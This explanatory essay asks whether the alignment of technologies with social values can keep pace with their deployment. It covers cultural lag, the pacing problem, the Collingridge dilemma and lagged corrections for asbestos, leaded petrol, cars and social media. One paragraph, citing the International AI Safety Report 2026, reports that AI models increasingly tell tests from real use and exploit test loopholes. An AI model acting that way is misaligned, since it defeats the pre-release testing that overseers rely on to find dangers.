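# Can the alignment of technologies with social values keep pace with their deployment?

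## What would it mean for values to keep pace with deployment?

New technologies change how people live, and societies adjust their customs, products and laws in response, usually after a delay. People tend to start using a machine, a chemical or a piece of software before anyone knows all its effects, and well before they have agreed what they want from it and built that into products and laws. Sociologists, lawyers and philosophers have studied this delay for about a century, in cases including factory machinery and the motor car. Much of the recent writing concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

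Deployment means putting a technology into real use, commercially or by a public body. Diffusion is its later spread through a population or an economy. The value alignment of a technology means making its design, behaviour and permitted uses fit the values of the people it affects, including those who did not buy it, such as pedestrians who breathe car exhaust. AI researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The wider sense applies to cars and food additives as well as chatbots.

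The three ways to align a technology with social values are design, testing and regulation. For example, a hypothetical cheap electric heater keeps running when someone knocks it over. Its users want affordable warmth, and they and their neighbours don't want the building to burn down. The manufacturer can design for both by fitting a switch that cuts the power when the heater tilts. A laboratory can test for the fault by tipping the heater onto a carpet before it goes on sale. A government can ban the sale of heaters without the switch. Each method depends on the others, because a laboratory tests only for failures that somebody has thought of, and a ban is hard to enforce without a test that defines compliance.

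### Three delays in the life of one product

Suppose nobody thinks of the switch. The heater goes on sale, and four years later a fire investigator publishes good evidence that it causes house fires. Those four years are the recognition lag, the time from first use to a credible warning. The manufacturer then disputes the figures, landlords complain about the price of a safer model, and the legislature takes three years to pass a binding rule. Those three years are the decision lag, the time from the warning to an agreed and binding response. Factories take two more years to retool and clear their stock. This is the implementation lag, which ends when products and conduct have changed. The whole process takes nine years, and longer for any household that keeps its old heater.

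Most of the argument about values happens in the middle period. The investigator can show that the heaters start fires, but people can't settle from fire statistics alone how much more a poor tenant should pay to make the family upstairs safer.

The damage from the delay depends on how fast the heaters spread as well as on how long the delay lasts. If the company sells a steady 10,000 heaters a year, it will have sold 90,000 unsafe ones by the end of the ninth year. If it sells 10,000 in the first year and doubles its sales every year, while the investigator, the legislature and the factories work exactly as fast as before, it will have sold 150,000 when the warning comes, 1.27 million when the legislature acts and 5.11 million by the end of the ninth year.

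### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn named this sort of delay "cultural lag". He separated material culture, such as tools, factories and natural resources, from the customs, laws and institutions people use to adapt to it, and argued that in modern times the material side mostly changes first. A memorial article, *William Fielding Ogburn*, describes the lag as a period of disequilibrium. It also reports that he thought inventions accumulate exponentially because each new one combines older ones, so the number of possible combinations grows with the number of existing inventions.

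Ogburn's most careful example was the industrial accident. Under the old law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could escape liability by showing, for instance, that a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. This did little harm while people worked with hand tools and accidents were few, but once railways and powered machinery made accidents common, it left many injured people with nothing. The remedy was workmen's compensation, which paid according to the injury without a lawsuit. Ogburn dated the need for it to between 1850 and 1870 and its general adoption in the industrial states of the US to about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

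The later date is reliable because it comes from counting statutes. The earlier one depends on both an estimate and a judgement. No accident figures existed for 1870, so Ogburn took a death rate from the 1910s, about one per thousand workers a year, and applied it to the 3.5 million men then in industrial jobs. That gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought was plenty to justify a law. Someone else might have set a different threshold. Any lag measured this way depends on a judgement about when the adjustment was due, and Ogburn warned that a proposal for reform does not prove that a society is behind.

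His example also shows that agreeing on a solution can take longer than finding one. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so American legislators knew of the idea for the last three decades of the delay but had not agreed to adopt it. Ogburn attributed this partly to the fact that one class suffered the injuries while the whole society had to change the law.

Lawyers later took up the same complaint but put more emphasis on speed. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, called it the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and ethics meant to govern it. In the book's chapter on law, Gary Marchant identifies two faults. First, legislators write rules as if conditions will not change. In 1990 the US Congress tied escalating penalties for smog to the ozone limit then in force, although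 the same statute told the environmental regulator to review that limit every five years. The regulator changed it in 1997, the penalties stopped making sense, and years of litigation followed. Second, the institutions have slowed down. Legislatures often wait for a disaster before they act, regulators have to produce ever more analysis to defend a rule in court, and judges follow precedent. When a federal appeals court heard the Microsoft monopoly case in 2001, it remarked that the six years since the conduct at issue were like "an eternity in the computer industry".

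Marchant supports his claims about technology with growth curves for transistors, patents, DNA sequences and internet hosts. For the law, he offers cases, some of which he calls anecdotal, and a long list of experts who say that it is behind. The two kinds of evidence can't be compared directly, because doubling the DNA sequences in a database does not double the number of situations for which the law has no answer, and a patent may never become a product. The legal cases are more persuasive than the curves, and one of them shows that a slow legislature can over-regulate as well as under-regulate by leaving an outdated rule in place. A 1958 law known as the Delaney Clause banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not amend the clause until 1996.

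Marchant also concedes that a fast rule may be a bad one, because premature regulation can lock in an inferior version of a technology. In 2011, he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, because nobody yet knew how it would develop. Regulators held back because they knew too little about the technology, and a faster procedure would not have changed that.

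### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, treated ignorance as central to the problem. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his reasoning. To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that it is, or will be, harmful, and they must be able to change it to prevent the harm. Collingridge claimed that people rarely meet both conditions at once. Early in a technology's life, they could change it easily but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

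Collingridge used the motor car as his example. In 1908 engineers and governments could have changed its design and use fairly easily, but nobody could have foreseen smog, lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Seventy years later those effects were obvious but very hard to change.

Collingridge gave an argument for each half of the dilemma. For the early period, he denied that better forecasting would help. A gambler decides under risk, knowing the possible outcomes and the probability of each. The people deciding about the car in 1908 could not even have listed the outcomes, let alone assigned them probabilities. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance. For the late period, he attributed the difficulty of change to interdependence. Other technologies grow up around a successful one, and to change it people must change them too. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological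 Risks*, describes constituencies that build up around a technology and want it to continue, though he also thinks the dilemma can be overcome in practice. Investment, habit, dependence and interest groups all make a technology harder to change, a process generally called entrenchment.

The textbook chapter *Technology in Society* summarizes all this as an inverse relation, in which the easier a technology's effects are to anticipate, the harder they are to control. This is too strong. Croy objects that most technologies are at neither extreme. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908, because they had eighty years of experience with cars. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the argument rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and they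 note that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". The dilemma is therefore better read as a tendency, strong for a technology unlike any other and weaker for one that resembles many others. Collingridge himself thought people could respond to it. He recommended decisions that are quick and cheap to correct, along with other strategies, such as keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling think later writers on responsible innovation have undervalued these other strategies.

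The pacing problem concerns the relative speed of technology and law, while the Collingridge dilemma concerns when knowledge and the power to act are available. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would still act thirty years late on a chemical that makes people ill thirty years after they touch it, because until then it would have no evidence to act on. A legislature that takes ten years over every bill would be late to regulate a dangerous device even if everyone understood the danger on the day it went on sale.

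Of the three lags, the pacing problem mainly concerns decision and implementation. The dilemma starts with recognition and adds a link between the lags that a comparison of speeds alone leaves out. The longer people wait for a credible warning, the more they will have built on the technology, and the longer decision and implementation will then take. If that is right, recognizing a problem a year earlier shortens the total delay by more than a year, because the other two lags shrink as well.

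Adam Thierer, a technology-policy writer sceptical of precautionary regulation, takes the opposite view in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). He starts from the author Larry Downes's law that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". He writes that the Collingridge dilemma is "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" that puts more stress on the problem's social causes and implies a solution, which is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are young. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes that others have also described the dilemma's question of timing as one of pacing.

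Thierer has a point about how people use Collingridge's dilemma, since several writers he quotes go straight from it to a call for early regulation. But he misreads Collingridge, because the early half of the dilemma is an argument against confident pre-emptive regulation: a young technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what to control it for. The pacing problem does not have that consequence, so the dilemma is not a restatement of it.

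Thierer has a stronger objection that applies to both ideas. Talk of a race between technology and law can suggest that technology moves by itself, a belief known as technological determinism. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) traces part of the worry about pacing to this belief. Thierer takes the milder view that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure, and that societies muddle through. If so, the speed of deployment is partly a choice, because companies decide when to release a product and governments decide what to permit and buy.

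For AI, this argument is called the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 international summit on AI safety, used the term for the position of policymakers who must weigh the benefits and risks of sudden advances without a large body of evidence. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), states the two sides more sharply: acting too early may entrench ineffective interventions, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Both sides differ a little from Collingridge's. In the early case, the intervention itself becomes entrenched, whereas Marchant feared that an early rule would lock in a poor version of the technology. In the late case, the report emphasizes the harm people suffer while they wait more than the difficulty of changing course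 afterwards. Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could then come to light only after deployment, which would lengthen the recognition lag that testing should have shortened.

### Three standards for keeping pace

People who disagree about whether values can keep pace with deployment may only be disagreeing about when values count as having caught up. If R, D and I are the recognition, decision and implementation lags in years, a corrected product reaches people R + D + I years after first use.

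The most demanding standard requires a rule before a technology's first use. Even a short total lag fails this standard, because the warning has to come from a forecast or a test rather than from experience. Some versions of the precautionary principle set this standard by requiring developers to prove a product harmless before anyone may use it. Collingridge would reply that no one knows enough to write such a rule for a truly new technology, though Croy's example of the electric car suggests that someone does for many products. Even then, the rule may become outdated, as the Delaney Clause did.

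A second possibility is to correct a technology before it causes serious harm. If H is the time from first use to such harm, this requires R + D + I to be less than H. People may learn from small accidents, such as a scorched carpet, before a house burns down, but with some technologies small accidents don't come first. Deciding which harms count as serious also requires a value judgment, and the family in the first house to burn will set a lower threshold than a national statistician.

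The third standard is that people must be able to correct a technology before it becomes entrenched. If E is the time until change becomes very difficult, R + D + I must be less than E. This standard allows a good deal of injury as long as people can still change course. In his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland considers whether the law might safely ignore a technology until it nears the market. He answers that technologies become "locked in", after which legislators may find it hard to impose an alternative, even one that was obviously better at the start. The standard's weakness is that nobody can know E in advance, and Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" or "late".

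The same history can pass one of these tests and fail another. The invented heater had no rule before first use, and it burned houses down for years. But a tilt switch is still cheap to add in the ninth year, since nothing else depends on the heater's lacking one, so the correction comes well before entrenchment. A messaging network that a whole country joins in two years could become very hard to change before it has hurt anybody. The American states acted far too late to prevent serious harm from industrial accidents, which by Ogburn's rough estimate killed 300,000 people between 1870 and 1910. But once the first state compensation law took effect, nearly all the heavily industrial states followed within about five years, which suggests that the old liability rules were less entrenched than their age implied.

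Whether values can keep pace with deployment therefore depends on the standard used, which also determines where effort should go. Requiring a rule before first use means funding forecasting and pre-sale testing. If it is enough to correct a technology before it becomes entrenched, some ignorance at launch is acceptable, and there is more reason to monitor how fast the technology spreads and how much people are building on it.

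## How long did slow corrections of earlier technologies take?

Asbestos, leaded petrol, cars without crash protection and social media were all widely used long before anyone controlled their harms, and historians know enough about them to roughly date the three lags. The fullest accounts of the first two are in two volumes of case studies on hazards that governments dealt with late, published by the European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body that informs policymakers. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) covered asbestos, and a second volume with the same title (European Environment Agency, 2013) added leaded petrol.

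Each row of the table follows one country's law. A warning counts as credible if a competent observer gave evidence or a reason for it. Effective control dates from the year the law began keeping the hazard out of new products or, for cars, requiring the main protective devices in new ones. The lags are in years.

| Technology | First commercial use | First credible warning | First binding rule | Effective control | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Implementation lag | Total |
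|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (UK) | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 | 19 | 33 | 68 | 120 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922 | 1973 | 1995 | −1 | 51 | 22 | 72 |
| Car safety (US) | 1896 | 1942 | 1966 | 1998 | 46 | 24 | 32 | 102 |
| Social media and children (Australia) | 2004 | 2021 | 2024 | Not yet | 17 | 3 | 2 so far | 22 so far |

Some of these dates could reasonably move by a decade or more, and the reasons differ from case to case.

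### Asbestos

Commercial asbestos mining began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, note that she had evidence from medical cases and from a microscope examination, which revealed sharp, glass-like particles. Women inspectors repeated the warning in 1909 and 1910, but nobody acted on the reports or refuted them.

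The government had a second chance to act on asbestos in 1906, when Montague Murray, a London doctor, told an inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray had only the patient's word for this, and he added that factories now did more to keep workers from breathing the dust. The inquiry did not check whether the other nine had died, and it left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases.

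In the late 1920s a medical inspector and a factory inspector examined 363 asbestos workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66% among those with at least twenty years in the job and zero among those with less than four. The inspectors published their findings in 1930, and the government regulated in 1931. So most of the 33-year decision lag passed before anyone did the study. Gee and Greenberg think that investigators could have surveyed workers' health and dust exposure in the early 1900s.

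The 1931 rules achieved little. They covered dust in parts of the manufacturing process but did not cover the people who installed and handled the finished material, whose exposure was often worse. The government barely used its legal power, and inspectors brought only two prosecutions in 37 years.

Asbestos turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had thought in 1931. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with twenty years' exposure at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. He published the result even though the directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They had traced earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which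 appeared about forty years later on average.

Because of that long latency, the industry could use the same argument repeatedly. By the time workers fell ill, factories had usually become less dusty, so a company could say that the deaths reflected old conditions and that present exposure was safe. Nobody could disprove this for another twenty to forty years, and by then conditions had improved again. Murray had made much the same argument in 1906. But some of the ignorance was real, since no legislator in 1931 could have written a rule about mesothelioma. For that disease, the ban came 39 years after the warning, compared with 101 years after Deane's report.

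In 1999, forecasters expected asbestos to cause between 250,000 and 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. Some of those deaths would have happened under any plausible policy, but a Dutch study estimated the harm caused by delay alone. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The study estimated that a ban in 1965, after most experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. The study's author was working for Greenpeace, so the figure is best treated as an advocate's estimate, though 28 years could plausibly matter that much when the disease has a forty-year latency.

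### Leaded petrol

A chemist warned about the dangers of leaded petrol before it went on sale. In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", the noise of fuel igniting too early. The following year Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Surgeon General then asked the company whether it had considered public health. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that it had done so very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol was on sale by early 1923.

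In 1924 workers making the lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate, and about a dozen died. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, records five deaths at one New Jersey refinery, where 80% of the affected workers had convulsions. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, after a conference that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory hands, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next forty years the manufacturers paid for every study of the additive.

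According to Collingridge, people can rarely both foresee a technology's harm and change course easily. In 1925 Americans could arguably do both. Experts had described the danger of leaded gasoline, sales had stopped after only two years, and alcohol blends were an alternative. Midgley himself had praised them in 1921, though he also said that alcohol would cost two dollars a gallon. But the doctors lacked proof that the small amounts of lead in street air hurt ordinary people, and the outcome depended on who had to supply that proof. The doctors wanted the industry to show that its product was safe, but the industry managed to make them show that it was dangerous.

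Without independent research, it was hard to challenge the industry's claim that leaded gasoline was safe. Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who ran the industry's laboratory, found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and in Mexican farmers who lived far from any factory, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless. The people he used for comparison were contaminated too, but his reasoning went almost unchallenged until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people now carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors.

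Leaded petrol was phased out in the United States partly because of health evidence and partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. General Motors sold its interest in the lead additive in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit converters to meet the new Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a reduction in lead on health grounds in 1973. The additive's manufacturers sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that the Act allowed regulators to act before harm occurred. The phase-out took until 1995.

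The warning about leaded petrol came before the first sale, so all the harm it did falls within the delay. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which nearly 80% of American children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The US reference value is now 3.5. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, or roughly two and a half points each. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Removing lead from food cans and house paint caused some of that fall, but the early part closely tracked the use of lead in petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in petrol halved and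 the average American's blood lead dropped by 37%.

### Car safety

The recognition lag for cars was 46 years. Cars were killing people in the 1890s, and everyone knew that crashes were deadly, but it took decades to recognize that the design of the car, as well as the behaviour of the driver, affects who survives one. In the meantime, governments and motoring organizations responded to deaths with licences, traffic lights and driver training. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, an American researcher who had survived an aeroplane crash, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that structures which spread the force of an impact could reduce injuries in aircraft and car accidents. Researchers at Cornell University applied the idea to cars in the 1950s.

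Manufacturers could have acted on this at once, but no federal agency had the power to make them. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused the industry of neglecting known safety designs, and General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. The company's president apologized before a Senate committee in March 1966, and Congress passed a law on vehicle safety standards that September. By then about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. The first standards, which included seat belts, applied to cars built from 1968.

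Seat belts protect only the people who wear them, though, and in 1984 only about one American in seven did. In 1970 regulators had ordered manufacturers to provide protection that worked without the occupant's help, by airbags or other means. After repeated postponements, a new administration withdrew the order in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled the withdrawal arbitrary and remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". In 1991 Congress made front airbags compulsory in all new passenger cars from the 1998 model year. If the belts of 1968 count as effective control, the implementation lag is two years instead of 32.

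The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. The estimate indicates how much protection earlier drivers and passengers lacked, though it does not directly measure the harm caused by the delay.

### Social media

Facebook opened in 2004. The table dates the first credible warning to 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal company research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. This is the most disputable date in the table, because academics had raised concerns years earlier and a sceptic might say that the case is still unproven. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed large surveys and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being.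 It is also hard to tell from surveys whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more of it, and there is no physical evidence, like the damage visible in a diseased lung, to settle the question.

A 1996 American statute has also made correction harder by largely shielding platforms from liability for what their users post. People suing the platforms have therefore had to argue that the product's design caused the harm.

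The binding rule in the table is Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which passed in 2024 and took effect in December 2025. It requires large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for systematic failure. The EU and Britain adopted broader online safety laws in 2022 and 2023, and counting from those would cut the decision lag to one or two years.

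The early results of Australia's social media ban for under-16s are weak. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the online safety regulator's first figures. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who had accounts before the ban either still had them in March or had opened new ones. The regulator blamed poor age checks, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026), and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine. Holt (2026) reported in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the same data showed no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

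A smaller independent study, led from the University of Newcastle in Australia, had similar results. It followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and that between 15% and 19% of the adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover, so the ban may have prevented an increase among the younger group. Both studies are short, and these figures measure how much children use the platforms, so they can't show whether anyone's mental health has improved. Even so, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws.

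In the United States, change has come through the courts, mostly in 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had broken state law thousands of times, with penalties of $375 million. The next day, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The trial judge let that $6 million verdict stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

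The largest case ended in August, two weeks into a federal trial, when Meta settled with nearly every state. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports a deal of 17 billion dollars with 47 states, while ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports up to 18 billion dollars and 48 states. Meta also agreed to new safety measures for children. New Mexico was not part of the deal. The judge there had already ordered Meta to pay another 567 million dollars and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. At the end of October, Meta settled with another teenager mid-trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

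These payments are large enough to change how a company behaves. But a settlement stops a trial before anyone rules on the evidence, so the scientific dispute is roughly where it was. Social media compares well with the other three cases only in that binding rules followed the warning much sooner. Those rules may not work, since asbestos had rules for 68 years before it was banned.

### What the European Environment Agency's cases can and cannot prove

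The European Environment Agency (EEA) asked the experts who wrote its 14 case studies in 2001 to identify the dates of early warnings, analyse how people had used or ignored the information, and describe the costs, benefits and lessons. For the second volume, it gave authors seven questions to structure their chapters and had experts review them. The EEA concludes that there was "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action" on the nine health hazards in that volume that governments tackled too late. The preface to Harremoës and colleagues suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

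The first volume draws twelve lessons from its cases, and several closely fit the histories above. One is to use the knowledge of lay people, which in 1898 would have meant listening to Deane. Another is to compare a technology with its alternatives, which the 1925 conference on leaded petrol was meant to do but did not. The volume also calls for long-term monitoring, tests that reflect real conditions of use, and action on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for complete proof.

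The people who wrote these histories were often close to the events. David Gee initiated the project, helped to edit the first volume and co-wrote the chapters on asbestos and leaded petrol. He had visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser. Herbert Needleman's own research on lead and children's IQ is part of the history he wrote with Gee. This casts little doubt on the dates, which come from official reports, statutes and court rulings, but it matters more for judgements of motive. For example, the claim that DuPont's economists had already decided against developing a safer additive rests on Needleman's memory of a conversation after dinner.

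A more serious problem is the selection of cases. The EEA says that most are "false negatives", hazards that someone warned about early but nobody acted to prevent. The second volume does include a chapter on false alarms, and the first covers the ozone layer, which governments moved to protect much faster. But nobody can estimate how often people ignore warnings from a collection made up mostly of ignored ones. Suppose doctors and inspectors issue 200 serious warnings in a decade, and governments act promptly on 180 of them. The other 20 turn into disasters. A historian who writes up 14 of those 20 will find an ignored warning every time, although governments heeded 90% of all the warnings. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the most important of the four dusty trades that Deane named in her report for 1898. To estimate how often warnings are ignored, someone would have to list them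 before anyone knew which were right, and follow them all.

The choice of cases also affects how the delay divides between noticing a hazard and acting on it. The EEA was looking for early warnings, so it was unlikely to include a hazard that nobody noticed for sixty years and that a government then banned within two. In the asbestos and leaded petrol cases, at least five-sixths of the delay came after the first warning, but this is only weak evidence that societies are slower to act than to notice. The table also cannot show whether corrections are getting faster, because a technology that is 22 years old cannot yet have a lag of a century.

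The cases can still refute a general claim, since one counterexample is enough, however it was found. The Collingridge dilemma implies that recognising a problem earlier should shorten the later lags. That may often be true, but leaded petrol had the earliest warning of the four technologies and the longest decision lag.

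## Why were some technologies brought under control in time?

The doctors who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s knew roughly what was wrong with it but couldn't keep it off the market. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues that a society needs both knowledge and control to manage such risks. It has to know what the risks are, which activities cause them and how, and it needs the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act on that knowledge. Parson agrees with Collingridge that there is a tension between knowledge and control, but he thinks experience since 1980 refutes the idea that this makes control impossible. Rich democracies have cut a lot of old pollution and limited the harm from many new technologies, so he asks what the risks they handled well have in common.

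### Three kinds of risk that are easier to control

New technologies often cause harm in ways that people already understand. People can know that a new boiler burns fuel and gives off soot without understanding every detail of it, and doctors already know what soot does to lungs. Parson writes that even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". He says most of the big environmental and safety successes of the previous forty years involved harms of this familiar kind.

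Regulation of these risks still tends to start late. People who want controls usually fail in their first attempt or two, because opponents can say that the source is too small to matter or that nobody knows how to clean it up. Both arguments get weaker as the technology spreads and engineers demonstrate cleaner versions. Collingridge expected growth to make a technology harder to control, but in Parson's account it can also make the case for control easier to win.

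Civil aviation belongs to a second group, in which people know less but have built precaution into the system. An airliner has too many interacting parts for anyone to list in advance every way it might crash, and most people who work in aviation will never experience a severe accident they could learn from. Designers therefore add backups so that one failure doesn't bring down the aircraft. The industry also tracks minor failures meticulously, and because aircraft are highly standardized, a lesson from one applies to many others. Nobody lobbies for more dangerous aeroplanes, so the arguments are about details. Fatal accidents had been declining for decades when Parson wrote.

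Parson puts nuclear power in the same group, a more contentious choice. He cites estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will kill about 4,000 more through cancer, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. But he warns that a low death toll does not prove that people are managing a rare and catastrophic risk well. They may have been lucky, and a few decades may be too short to tell. This doubt applies much less to aviation, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and a one-in-a-million failure soon shows up, whereas the world has only a few hundred power reactors.

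The third group consists of extreme risks from scientific research. Parson's examples are early genetic engineering, experiments to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. These risks are the least understood of any group, because nobody has done the experiments before and experts disagree about whether the danger is even worth discussing. But they are also the easiest to control, because public agencies fund much of the work and most of the researchers know one another. Parson is least sure about calling these cases successes. If the experts really knew so little, their risk assessments may have been little more than a formality, and the good outcomes may have been luck.

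### Three kinds that are harder

Nearly all of the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half-century began when scientists found a new way for something to cause harm. Parson lists smog from car exhausts, pesticides that build up in animals' fat, acid rain and the loss of the ozone layer. Other scientists need time to check such a claim, companies defending a product raise further doubts, and the government may have no law or agency that covers the problem. Parson therefore expects that whether the mechanism of harm is new predicts delay better than whether the technology is new.

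Other risks depend mainly on how people respond to a technology. When cars use less fuel, for example, people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. Parson's examples of stronger effects include smartphones, social media and genetic enhancement of children. The harm in these cases is hard to foresee early because it depends on what millions of people will choose to do. It is also hard to control, because rules about the technology itself may not prevent the harm, and rules about people's behaviour are difficult to enforce and may infringe their liberty.

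The last type that Parson considers hard to control is loosely defined technology, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI, where one name covers many different activities. People argue for or against the whole category even though the risks vary enormously within it, and legislators struggle to write a rule that covers the right activities. He points out that scientists easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

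Parson says these types overlap and don't cover everything. He also derived them from past outcomes, so they still need testing on other cases. Leaded petrol is hard to classify. It looks like a familiar mechanism, because people had known for centuries that lead is poisonous and anyone could measure how much of it went into petrol. Yet the first binding rule came 51 years after the first warning. Parson could reply that the mechanism was new, since he counts harm from doses previously thought too small to matter as new. But doctors and the industry disagreed about whether such small doses were harmful, so nobody in 1925 could have been certain which type of risk they faced.

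### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, using genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that Pollack feared the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work.

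By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Worried colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

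The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the scientists trying to rank hazards with hardly any data, and they had stopped the experiments that could supply it. On the third evening, a law professor explained negligence and strict liability to them, and mentioned that the Secretary of Labor might end up writing their rules. This made them more determined to write the rules themselves. The next day, they approved a statement that most work could resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause. A day later, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as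 interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The NIH released full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary good practice at the lowest level to airlocks and showers at the highest. For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH eased the rules in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had done no harm.

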